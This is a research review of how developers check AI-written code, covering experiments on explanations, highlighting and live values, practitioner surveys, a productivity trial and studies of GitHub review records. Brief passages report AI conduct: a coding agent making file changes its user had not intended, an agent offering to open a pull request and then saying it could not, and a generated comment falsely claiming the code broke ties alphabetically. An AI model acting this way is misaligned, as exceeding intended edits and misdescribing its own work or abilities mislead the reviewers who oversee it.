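To help people check AI output better, a tool might explain a recommendation, mark doubtful code, or hold back its review until the reviewer asks for it. Several experiments on such aids did not measure how often people accepted wrong output, so they cannot show whether the aid reduced overreliance.

### Explaining a review

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine small pull requests from a public collection of Python algorithms. GPT-4o had already reviewed each one and recommended accepting or rejecting it. Participants judged three pull requests with only the recommendation, three with the recommendation and a list of reasons, and three with a full explanation that also highlighted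 passages in the code. Hovering over a highlighted passage opened a longer account of the evidence behind the AI's comment.

The team measured trust with a questionnaire that included the item "I can count on it to be correct all the time." They also counted how often people's decisions matched the AI's.

| | Recommendation only | With reasons | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
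| Decisions that matched the AI's | 68 of 102 (67%) | 91 of 102 (89%) | 79 of 102 (77%) |
| Average seconds per pull request | 164 | 148 | 166 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, trust differed significantly only between the full explanation and the bare recommendation. Agreement differed significantly only between the version with reasons and the bare recommendation. The differences in time were not significant (p = 0.57).

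The AI's recommendation always matched what the project's maintainers had decided, so by the study's standard it was never wrong, and every disagreement with it was underreliance. The disagreement rate was 33% with the bare recommendation, 11% with reasons and 23% with the full explanation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment could not measure overreliance.

An increase in trust or agreement could make overreliance worse. Suppose that 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong and that explanations are equally persuasive for right and wrong recommendations. Reviewers who agree 67% of the time would reject about 7 of the 20 wrong ones, while those who agree 89% of the time would reject about 2. The second group would still make more correct decisions overall (about 73 against 60), because most recommendations are right. A good explanation should make people agree more with right recommendations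 and less with wrong ones.

Full explanations may encourage more scrutiny. All the written comments that questioned the AI's reasoning came from the full-explanation condition. One participant noticed that the AI's argument seemed to contradict its recommendation to reject a change, and accepted the change. That was a mistake by the study's standard, but checking the argument in this way could also expose a flawed recommendation. The evidence is weak because agreement did not differ significantly between the full explanation and the version with reasons (p = 0.063). An error in the random assignment also made some pull requests appear more often in one condition than another.

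### Highlighting doubtful code

A language model writes code in tokens, short pieces such as a word or a symbol, and gives each possible next token a probability. One way to help developers is to highlight the tokens the model gave a low probability. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with highlighting the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit.

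The difference is easiest to see in code. This function is a simplified version of one of their tasks, writing a number in base 7.

```python
def to_base_7(num):
    digits = ""
    while num > 0:
        digits = str(num % 7) + digits
        num = num // 7
    return digits + "0"
```

The number 10 should become "13", but the function returns "130" because the last line adds an extra zero. The figures below are hypothetical, but the cut-offs come from the study, which highlighted tokens with a probability below 69.4% under the first method and tokens that at least four of six programmers had changed under the second.

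| Token | Model's probability | Programmers who changed it | Highlighted by probability? | Highlighted by predicted edits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `digits`, where it first appears | 30% | 0 of 6 | Yes | No |
| `"0"` in the last line | 95% | 5 of 6 | No | Yes |

The model gives the name `digits` a low probability because many other names would have worked equally well, but it gives the stray zero a high probability even though the zero is wrong. In the actual base 7 task, the first method highlighted correct words such as "if" and "return", and the second highlighted only the unwanted zero.

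Thirty employees of a large technology company each corrected three faulty programs written by a 2022 Codex model: one without highlights, one with highlights based on the model's probability, and one with highlights based on predicted edits. They had ten minutes per program and could run tests. On average, they took 9.3 minutes and passed 38% of the tests without highlights, 9.6 minutes and 30% with probability highlights, and 8.6 minutes and 50% with edit highlights. They were significantly faster with edit highlights than with probability highlights (p = 0.003), but the time saved compared with no highlights was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed were not significant (p = 0.145).

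Highlights based on predicted edits also changed what people edited. Participants left 35% of the highlighted tokens unchanged, compared with 54% of the same tokens when they were not highlighted. Highlights based on the model's probability made little difference (74% against 77%).

The comparison gave predicted edits an advantage, because the predictions came from people who had already corrected the same programs using tests. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody had corrected yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that it could learn from users' past edits, but note that it would then learn nothing about mistakes that users overlook. To reduce overreliance, a tool most needs to highlight those overlooked mistakes.

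Neither method can highlight code that is missing. Deleting the stray zero in the base 7 task was enough to pass the tests but left one case unhandled. In the simplified function, that case is the number 0, which would produce an empty string. Three of the nine participants with highlights based on predicted edits submitted code with this gap, as did two of the eleven without highlights. These numbers are too small to show an effect, but several participants said they assumed unhighlighted code was correct.

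#### Later work on highlighting

More recent research gives little reason to return to using the model's own probability. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that existing measures of a model's uncertainty give only partial evidence that its code will fail, and are more useful for some models than others.

In *HILDE*, Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) tried to make highlights more selective. Their tool, also called HILDE, uses a second model to judge how much the first model's alternatives for each token would change the program, and highlights only the choices that would make a significant difference. The user can open a list of alternatives, read how they differ and select one, for example to replace a weak method of scrambling stored passwords with a stronger one.

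The team tested HILDE on four short security tasks in Python and C, one of them based on the directory task from the Stanford experiment. They chose tasks on which the model was likely to write vulnerable code. The 18 participants, 16 of them students, used both HILDE and an ordinary assistant. With HILDE, they wrote significantly fewer vulnerabilities and corrected significantly more of the vulnerabilities it suggested.

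The HILDE result is direct evidence of reduced overreliance, because participants started from faulty suggestions and let fewer of them through. However, HILDE combines highlights, alternatives and explanations, so the result does not show which of them helped. The combination probably matters. Participants in the 2023 study said they could not tell from highlights alone what to change, and they saw little use in a list of alternative tokens because they could type a small correction faster themselves. HILDE rewrites the code that follows to fit the user's choice, and users can learn from its explanations about a risk they did not know of. HILDE may help less when the model leaves out a whole step, such as the server-name check that nobody added in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment.

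### Showing what the code does

Another approach is to make the code easier to test. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, built an editor that continuously shows the values a program produces at each line. They randomly assigned 17 people, mostly students, to use either this editor (eight people) or a version in which they had to run the program themselves (nine people).

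One task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text, breaking ties alphabetically. Participants saw five AI suggestions, all wrong. Three of the nine people without live values submitted a wrong program that they believed was correct, while none of the eight with live values did. This result is promising, but the difference is not significant (p = 0.206) and could be due to chance.

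Of the three participants who made mistakes, one never ran the code. The other two tried only one suggestion each and did not notice that the example contained a tie. One of these two had relied on a comment in the generated code, which incorrectly said that the code resolved ties alphabetically. An explanation can therefore cause overreliance when people accept it instead of testing the code.

The group with live values had a median time almost four minutes longer on this task, but the difference was not statistically significant. It disappeared when the team left out people whose answers were wrong.

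### Showing the review at the start or on request

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar. Ten employees each reviewed two of the company's real pull requests. For one, an AI assistant gave them a summary and a list of possible problems before they started, while for the other it answered only when they asked. The researchers rotated which pull request came with which version of the assistant, then interviewed the participants.

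Most participants preferred to see the AI's review at the start, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask for it when they knew the code well or wanted more control. One worried about being "a bit colored" by the AI's suggestions and missing something else. Another said they would let the AI do most of the work on small, low-risk changes.

The researchers did not measure faults found or time spent, and people's preferences may be a poor guide to what helps them check. People most wanted the AI's review for unfamiliar code, where they would also be least able to notice its mistakes.

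Firmer evidence on the order in which people see AI output comes from outside programming. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read an AI summary of a product along with user reviews. The summary influenced their opinions and intention to buy significantly more when they saw it first, whereas the user reviews had the same influence regardless of order. This supports the advice to review code manually before consulting the AI. But an opinion about a product has no correct answer, so the study measured influence rather than overreliance.

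### Making people commit first

Some designs require reviewers to complete a step, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function, before they can rely on the AI. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests asking reviewers for their own answer before showing them the agent's, or for an evidence-based reason before they accept a high-risk change.

No controlled experiment appears to have tested either step in code review. The main evidence is an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who gave 199 participants AI advice on decisions unrelated to programming. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), forcing steps significantly reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people found the stricter versions less pleasant to use. The effect also varied from person to person.

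In the study of explained reviews, Gao and colleagues required everyone to write a reason for each decision, because some people in a pilot had finished so quickly that the team suspected shallow reviewing. Since the requirement applied to everyone, its effect cannot be measured. Even with it, 30 of the 306 answers gave no specific reason. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that such a requirement can teach experienced reviewers to enter meaningless text, and recommends against adding the same friction to every change.

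### Guiding people through large changes

When a coding agent changes ten files at once, a reviewer needs more than a few highlighted words to know where to start. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 17 practitioners to design a better process. Seven of them returned for a second workshop and sketched a three-stage review. The reviewer first sees an overview of the whole change, then a risk assessment of each file, and finally small groups of related edits. In the second stage, another model acts as a "judge" and marks possible problems with red, yellow and green lights.

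The team showed an animated demonstration of the design to 43 practitioners, who rated the three stages between 3.50 and 3.91 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. Two thirds agreed that the tool would help them judge whether AI-written changes were trustworthy, and 63% expected it to take less effort than their current tools.

The respondents gave their expectations without using the tool, and about a third had attended one of the earlier workshops, so the survey cannot show whether the design would help reviewers find more faults. The lights could themselves cause overreliance if reviewers skip the files marked green, just as some participants in the highlighting study assumed that unhighlighted code was correct.

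### Which aids reduced the acceptance of wrong output

| Aid | Acceptance of wrong output | What people felt or expected | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained AI reviews | Not tested | More trust | No significant difference |
| Highlights based on the model's probability | No improvement | Rated slightly unhelpful | No saving |
| Highlights based on predicted edits | More tests passed, not significant | Rated neutral | About 40 seconds less per task, marginal |
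| HILDE | Significantly fewer vulnerabilities | Helped people work out what they wanted | Adds the work of comparing alternatives |
| Live values | None of 8 people, against 3 of 9, not significant | Slightly less confidence, not significant | No significant difference |
| AI review at the start or on request | Not tested | Most preferred it at the start | Not measured |
| Three-stage review | Not tested | Most expected less effort | Not measured |
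| Forcing steps, outside programming | Significantly reduced | Less pleasant to use | Adds a step |

HILDE has the strongest evidence in programming, but it comes from 18 people. HILDE and the forcing steps both give people more to do. HILDE has them compare alternatives, and the forcing steps have them think before accepting an answer.

Average times can also make overreliance look efficient, because a person who accepts a wrong answer without checking finishes early. A fair estimate of how long work takes with an aid would include the time someone later spends finding and repairing the faults the aid failed to prevent, which none of these experiments measured.

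## What developers do and say when they check AI code

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the tasks and often decided when people would see the AI's output. Observing developers as they code comes closer to showing which checks they make unprompted, and interviews and surveys add developers' own accounts.

### Security in 14 coding sessions

*From Preventive to Reactive* reports a study of 15 professional engineers with one to five years of experience. In interviews, the engineers first described how they handled security at work. Fourteen of them then used Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, while a researcher watched. They chose whether to add a feature to a web application, set up a new project or fix a bug. No task description asked for security.

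None of the 14 participants mentioned security in a first prompt, although they had just been discussing it. One passage of the paper gives the number as 12. Only two noticed a security problem that the task had not pointed out.

One of the two engineers was adding a feature that lets users update their profiles. The task description listed a user ID among the data to be sent, and the agent's code accepted whatever ID it received, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending that person's ID. The engineer saw immediately that nothing checked who was making the request.

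The other engineer was fixing a bug that mixed up people's files when several of them uploaded at once. After the agent fixed it, the engineer asked whether any security concerns remained. The agent raised a type of attack that overloads a server, which the engineer had not considered. Unlike the first engineer, who had to know what a secure version looks like, this one needed only the habit of asking and a model that could identify the problem.

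The other 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

The researchers conclude that AI assistants lead developers to think about security when reviewing code rather than when writing it. The sessions alone can't establish this, because no participant worked without the agent. Participants in Mousavi and colleagues' study made similar omissions without Copilot, so some of the omissions here would probably have happened anyway. Postponing security until the review does little harm if the developer then looks for flaws, but most of these engineers did not.

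People may behave differently at work than they did in the study. One participant was satisfied with the output for research purposes but said that "in actual job life, I wouldn't be". On the other hand, being observed and talking about security probably made participants more careful than usual. The researchers also found that performance did not depend on whether people had started their careers before or after AI tools became common, but with only two successes, they could hardly have detected a difference.

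### Ways of checking

In the interviews, the engineers described more careful habits than most of them showed in the sessions. Several said they treated the AI as a junior colleague whose work needs checking, but they did not reliably ask for security.

One engineer reads generated code first, following the function calls and the values passed between them, and runs it on his own machine only if it seems reliable. Another considers manual testing the main check. A third uses the AI's logic as an outline and rewrites almost all of it, but admits to becoming "lazy with AI tools" and not reading code line by line. Several engineers check production code more strictly than internal or experimental code.

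Some engineers restrict their coding agents so they have less to check. One removed his agent's permission to write files after it made changes he had not intended. Another approves each edit separately.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads in which developers discuss code review. Some describe reviewers who skim because they have too many changes to read, or who "pattern-match against 'looks professional' and approve faster". Based on such claims, the paper proposes a theory with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them. In this theory, a heavy workload and polished code make reviewers read less closely, and scepticism about AI makes them read more closely.

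The theory reflects what practitioners believe. Public posts over-represent early adopters and companies with something to sell, and AI may have written some of them. A language model did the first round of sorting and labelling. Agarwal and colleagues propose the theory for others to test.

The quoted passages about skimming mostly describe other people, such as senior developers who approve code because it looks right. An engineer in the interviews said that others were "just blindly accepting the code". By contrast, the writer who reads every line "like it's a puzzle" is describing their own work. Overreliance may be easier to notice or admit in other people.

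In a 2025 Saarland University study of 19 programmers, those working with Copilot questioned its suggestions less than those working in pairs questioned each other's. Another 2025 study, by Sabouri and colleagues, found that developers kept only 52% of the AI code they had accepted, so acceptance counts overstate how much AI code people end up relying on. The 52% figure does not measure overreliance, because developers may delete good code and keep faulty code.

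Each way of checking can miss certain faults.

| Way of checking | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | Crashes, and wrong results on the inputs tried | Untried inputs, and protections that the program runs without |
| Reading line by line | Faulty logic, and omissions the reader knows to look for | Risks the reader has never heard of |
| Skimming for code that looks right | Odd style or obviously misplaced code | Faults inside conventional-looking code |
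| Accepting now and fixing later | Faults that cause visible trouble | Faults without symptoms, and code that nobody reopens |
| Asking the model what is wrong | Omissions the model recognises when asked | Anything the model overlooks again |

Developers can combine these methods, but running the code, skimming it and fixing problems later would probably all fail to catch the missing identity check in the profile feature. The omission causes no error, the code around it looks ordinary, and nobody has a reason to return to it.

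### What 239 reviewers report

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, asking each of them matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Respondents trusted AI-written changes less at first and described different ways of deciding whether to approve the two kinds of pull request.

| Reported practice | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Usually approves once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
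| Usually approves after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Blocks the change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves the change and records the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Runs or inspects tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrites some of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Pauses the review if ownership of the change is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

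All these differences are statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. However, respondents reported using about as many methods to check difficult logic in AI-written changes (2.9 on average) as in human-written ones (3.0). They say they use tests more for AI-written changes but are less willing to approve such a change because it has tests. These answers are compatible, since a test can expose a fault when it fails without proving much when it passes.

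Respondents also ranked eight review activities by how much time they take. Running the code ranked seventh for human-written changes and fifth for AI-written ones, behind reasoning about the logic, checking the tests, reading the surrounding code and working out what the change is for. The ranks don't measure hours, so the survey can't show whether AI-written changes take longer to review.

Among 158 people who described what makes AI-written changes harder to approve, the most often mentioned difficulty was missing knowledge of the project (40.5%), ahead of code that looks right but is wrong (29.1%). Reviewers who know the project are well placed to spot problems caused by missing project knowledge, but newcomers may not be.

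These reports of stricter reviewing contrast with the label experiments by Singh and colleagues and by Butler and colleagues, which changed only the label on the code and found no clear effect on decisions or ratings. The survey respondents were thinking of real pull requests, where human and AI code may also differ in size, quality and whether anyone can explain it. They may also have overstated their care, because being asked to compare human and AI work directly can prompt people to report a difference. Even so, about half gave the same approval criterion for human and AI code.

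### Which changes get a closer look

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports further answers from what appears to be the same group, since the recruitment, response counts and demographics match. The two papers therefore do not independently confirm each other.

Respondents rated how likely they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automatic tests. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

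| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring that should not change behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gap is largest for restructuring, where the author claims that the program behaves as before but the existing tests may not be thorough enough to prove it. The gap is small for changes to security-sensitive code because hardly anyone would accept one without an explanation, whoever wrote it.

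Overreliance is most likely on changes that look routine. Nearly three quarters of respondents would accept an AI-written cleanup without further explanation, and the person who labels a change as cleanup may be wrong. Respondents might still read the change before accepting it, but they were not asked how closely they would read. Rahman and colleagues also note that the question about AI always came second and referred to explanation from a human, so the gaps between answers about human and AI code are upper limits on the effect of authorship.

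Among reviewers, 77.8% also reported having more changes to review since AI-written pull requests became common in their projects. Many now set conditions before they start a review: 66.5% want the tests to pass and 56.9% want a clear description, while 64.9% postpone or skip changes with a vague, generic description. These conditions save time, but a model can write a clear description as easily as it writes the code, so a faulty change can still meet the description requirement.

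Of the 200 respondents who described a relevant change in their habits, 62.5% said they checked code more actively, for example by running it locally. One no longer just skimmed added tests, because generated tests often check nothing useful. Others had stopped writing long educational comments on changes that looked like unedited AI output, which saves reviewers' time but gives contributors less chance to learn.

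### Where "96% distrust it, 48% check it" comes from

Another claim is that 96% of developers distrust AI-written code but only 48% always check it. The figures come from Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), an online survey of 1,149 people, nearly all in software development, who had used AI at work in the past year. Sonar sells SonarQube, a tool for checking code, and the report devotes a chapter to SonarQube, calling it "the essential verification layer for AI code".

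Both figures depend on how Sonar grouped the answers. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement "I trust that AI code is functionally correct" on a five-point scale. Only 4% chose "completely agree". The other 96% includes those who "somewhat agree", so it measures a lack of complete trust, which is a sensible attitude to any code.

Of the respondents, 48% completely agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it" (saving it to the project's history). The other four answers received 27%, 11%, 11% and 3%. It is unclear which of these shares belong to the two "disagree" options, but together those options received between 14% and 38%. Respondents who disagreed may still check their code most of the time.

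The claim became stronger as others repeated it. The headline of ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* stated that nearly half of software developers "don't check" AI-generated code, and that 38% skip checks because of the effort of reviewing it. In Sonar's survey, however, 95% reported spending at least some effort on reviewing, testing and correcting AI output, and the 38% were those who find AI-written code harder to review than a colleague's.

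The real share who always check could be lower than 48%. People tend to agree with statements in a questionnaire, which is why Rahman and colleagues avoided this format, and few developers like to admit they skip checks. The survey has no record of what respondents did, so it can't show how much these tendencies raised the figure.

A developer who does not fully trust AI code may reasonably check a throwaway script less than a payment system, so the gap between 96% and 48% is not evidence of carelessness.

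### Felt speed and measured speed

Developers' reports about their own work can be wrong even when they have no reason to mislead. The clearest evidence comes from a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks in established open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years.

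The team randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI. Because this design compares the same people on similar work, differences in ability matter less than in experiments that put people in separate groups.

Becker and colleagues compared the time the tasks took with developers' estimates of the effect of AI, made before and after the work. The last column applies each figure to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

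| | Effect of AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected beforehand | 24% less time | 76 |
| Believed afterwards | 20% less time | 80 |
| Measured | 19% more time | 119 |

Doing the work barely changed the developers' minds about AI, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time. It had actually slowed them down, though by how much is uncertain. A participant's essay on domenic.me gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 40% more time.

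The trial covered only developers who knew their projects well, using tools from the first half of 2025. Such developers have less to gain from an assistant. In a post quoted in *Study on AI Coding Tools* (2025), METR called the result "a snapshot of early-2025 AI capabilities in one relevant setting". Its 2026 follow-up gave no firm estimate. Many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI and withheld some from the study, so the remaining tasks were not a fair sample of their work. It is therefore unclear whether AI slows such developers down today.

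The gap between what METR's developers believed and what was measured is more useful for judging surveys than the slowdown itself. Among Sonar's respondents, 82% agreed that AI helps them code faster, and they reported an average productivity gain of 35%. METR's developers would have given similar answers. To judge how much time AI saved, people have to guess how long the same task would have taken without it, because they can't observe that.

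Developers can remember whether they ran or read the code, so their reports are probably more reliable about that than about whether they checked it well enough. They don't know about a fault they missed until something goes wrong. The engineers in the watched sessions who were satisfied with insecure code had no sign that they had overlooked anything.

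## Review records from real projects

Unlike surveys and interviews, review records don't depend on what developers remember and are willing to admit. For every pull request, GitHub and similar sites store the author, the time of each step, the lines changed, the commits (saved steps of the work), the comments and the outcome. They also store formal reviews, in which a reviewer approves the change, requests corrections or only comments. Researchers can download these records for thousands of projects. But the records don't include how long anyone read the code, whether they ran it, or whether the code was correct.

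### How researchers identify AI-written changes

Pull requests usually have no field for AI authorship, so researchers look for traces of AI use. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. They searched for commit markers such as the footer "Generated with Claude Code", accounts belonging to coding agents, and branches (separate working copies of the code) whose names start with a tool's usual prefix, such as "codex/".

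Branch names are not always reliable evidence that a developer used an AI tool. Bodkin and colleagues checked samples of pull requests that had been identified by branch name alone. They found firm evidence of the tool's use in 98% of those with the prefix "copilot/" but only 42% of those with "claude/". They could not decide the rest, because a developer can choose such a name or continue an agent's work by hand.

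Many AI-written changes leave no trace. A developer who pastes code from a chat window adds no marker, and some projects combine all the commits of a pull request into one, which can erase the markers. The team's figure of 17% of pull requests for the second quarter of 2026 is therefore a minimum. The pull requests without traces probably contain a good deal of AI-written code too, which would make any difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

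In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) corrected the same kind of error in an existing dataset by removing 1,044 pull requests from its human-written group after finding that bots or AI agents had created them.

### What a merge without comments can mean

A reviewer may merge a change without commenting because they trust the author or the tool, are in a hurry, or find the change too trivial to discuss. Someone may also have checked it elsewhere, for example by running it locally or talking it over with the author. A maintainer who directs a coding agent may read the code before the agent opens the pull request. The record looks the same in every case, and the merge counts as overreliance only if the code was wrong.

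Researchers also disagree about what counts as a review. Duma and colleagues treat every pull request without comments as unreviewed, because they cannot identify silent approvals in their data. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) count silent approvals as reviews in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, their study of a software company where reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything. By April 2026, 68% of the company's pull requests had a human review by this definition, but only about 21% had one with a comment.

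*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Haste or misplaced trust could explain this, but it may also be that occasional contributors mostly submit small, simple changes. The paper leaves the analysis of task types to future research.

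### Who reviews AI-written changes

Duma and colleagues analysed 33,596 pull requests that AI agents opened in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (bookmarks from users). They then compared AI-written and human-written pull requests in projects that had both.

| | AI-written, all projects | AI-written, projects with both | Human-written, projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
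| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed only by AI agents | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 16% | 30% | 31% |

In total, 61% of AI-written pull requests had no recorded review, and AI agents alone reviewed 59% of the rest. But in projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing each kind about equally often. The pull requests with no recorded review came mainly from the other projects, where about 74% of AI-written pull requests had none. Some of these projects may have only one active maintainer, and so nobody else to review changes. The data do not show that reviewers in a given project neglect AI-written changes more than human-written ones.

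The kind of human involvement did differ between human-written and AI-written pull requests. In projects with both, people were the only reviewers of 25% of the reviewed human-written pull requests and 8% of the reviewed AI-written ones. About a quarter of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Someone may write such an instruction after reading the code closely or after only glancing at a failed check. The researchers classed the remaining comments as human review, but these include "lgtm" ("looks good to me") and "thanks", so they too are weak evidence of scrutiny.

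The share of pull requests counted as reviewed depends on how review is defined. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) reports that 7,408 of 33,596 pull requests (22%) received reviewer feedback. In a set of the same size, Duma and colleagues found a recorded review on 39% and human participation on 16%.

### Longer conversations about AI-written code

People who do comment on AI-written code seem to have longer exchanges about it. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 conversations about specific blocks of code in 300 open-source projects. Conversations started by a human reviewer averaged 1.76 comments when a person had written the code and about 1.97 when an AI agent had. This 11.8% increase amounts to roughly one extra comment in every five conversations.

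The extra comments may not reflect closer checking. An agent often answers a reviewer automatically, whereas a human author may simply make the correction. In one 16-turn exchange, the agent offered to create a separate pull request and then replied that it could not, and the reviewer complained that it should have said so before offering. Conversations about human-written code led directly to a related code change more often than those about AI-written code (47.6% against 17.5%). This may be because agents respond to criticism less well, or because projects abandoned AI-written changes more often, since Zhong and colleagues count a correction only if the pull request merged.

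The sample also includes only conversations, so a pull request that somebody merged without reading doesn't affect the average. Reviewers could discuss some AI-written changes at length and approve many others with little scrutiny. Only 6,519 of the conversations, about 2%, involve a person reviewing AI-written code.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Pull requests from all five agents it examined merged faster on average than human-written ones, although those from four of the agents drew more comments. The paper suggests that developers may give Codex, whose pull requests merged fastest, simpler or better-defined tasks. A quick merge after several comments is therefore ambiguous too.

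### How weighting removes a gap in review rates

Bodkin and colleagues measured the share of merged pull requests that a person other than the author had formally reviewed. When they pooled all the projects, the rate was about 80% for pull requests without traces of AI and typically lower for those with traces. The median monthly gap was 8.1 percentage points. When they averaged the projects' own rates and gave more weight to projects with more contributors, there was no longer a consistent gap.

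The reason is confounding, which occurs when a third factor, here the project, influences both of the things being compared. Some projects review a smaller share of all their changes. If AI-written changes also make up more of what those projects merge, AI-written changes will look neglected even if no reviewer treats them differently. The following hypothetical example has two projects, each with one review rate for all its changes.

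| | Human-written | AI-written | Core contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A reviews 85% of all changes | 765 of 900 | 85 of 100 | 40 |
| Project B reviews 35% of all changes | 35 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 10 |
| Both projects, pooled | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | |
| Both projects, weighted by contributors | 75% | 75% | |

Pooling produces a gap of 20 points although neither project treats the two kinds of change differently. Half of the AI-written changes come from Project B, but only a tenth of the human-written ones do, so B's low review rate pulls down the AI figure much more. The weighted calculation gives each project the same influence on both figures:

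weighted rate = (40 × 85% + 10 × 35%) ÷ 50 = 75%

The real figures for February 2026 look much the same. When the projects were pooled, reviewers covered 79.8% of the pull requests without AI traces and 61.9% of those with them. After weighting, the figures were 76.3% and 74.6%.

The weighted figures are less precise. The 95% interval for AI-written changes in that month runs from 67.7% to 81.2%, so a difference of several points in either direction is still possible. The two averages also cover different sets of projects, 701 for changes without AI traces and 306 for changes with them. Comparing both kinds of change within each project would be a stricter test.

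The pooled rate is still the relevant one for an organisation that wants to know how much AI-written code enters its products without human review, whatever the cause. The weighted rate is better for judging whether AI authorship makes reviewers less careful, and it shows no sign of that effect.

Bodkin and colleagues also separated 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, which they attribute to automated tools. By 2026, people reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' changes. They defined the group by volume alone and did not check whether AI had written the code.

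### Field tests of AI review comments

AI tools also comment on code that people have written. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), Cihan, Haratian and colleagues studied the introduction of a GPT-4 review bot at Beko, a home-appliance manufacturer. They analysed 4,335 pull requests from three projects, 1,568 of which came after the bot arrived. Human reviewers could still comment.

On average, a pull request took 5 hours 52 minutes to close before the bot was introduced and 8 hours 20 minutes afterwards, though the projects differed widely.

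| Project | Time to close, before | Time to close, after | Human comments per pull request, before | Human comments per pull request, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min | 0.50 | 0.49 |

All three changes in closing time are statistically significant, but the study had no comparison group of projects without the bot. Holidays, new staff or a different mix of tasks could have contributed, and Cihan and colleagues note that much of their data came from the summer. Longer closing times could mean that developers were fixing real problems or dealing with useless comments.

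In Project 2, the most interesting case for overreliance, pull requests closed in half the time while human comments fell by more than three quarters. Reviewers may have left the work to the bot, the bot may have caught problems they would otherwise have pointed out, or the changes may have become easier to review. The records are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Of 22 developers who answered a survey, 14 thought the bot had slightly improved code quality. Ten thought it had sped up development, although closing times rose in two of the three projects. Respondents also rated how many of the bot's findings they could have made themselves, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Ten chose 3 and six chose 2. One respondent worried that reviewers would stop looking because "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". That would be automation bias, but the controlled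 experiment by Tufano and colleagues did not establish whether it happens.

*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), a larger study of open-source projects, points to a small effect on speed in the other direction. The chance of merging at any given moment was about 4% higher for pull requests reviewed by GitHub's Copilot Reviewer. For pull requests written by bots, the chance was 21.5% lower. Neither speed nor merging shows whether the tool's comments were right.

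### What "resolved" proves about an AI comment

Cihan and colleagues' best-known result is that pull request authors marked 73.8% of the bot's comments as "resolved". The company required them to label each comment before closing a pull request. "Resolved" meant they had carried out the suggestion, "won't fix" meant the comment was faulty or impossible to act on, and "closed" meant they had left it for some other reason. Of 1,408 labelled comments, 21.3% received "won't fix". The share marked as resolved ranged from 55% in Project 1 to 90% in Project 3.

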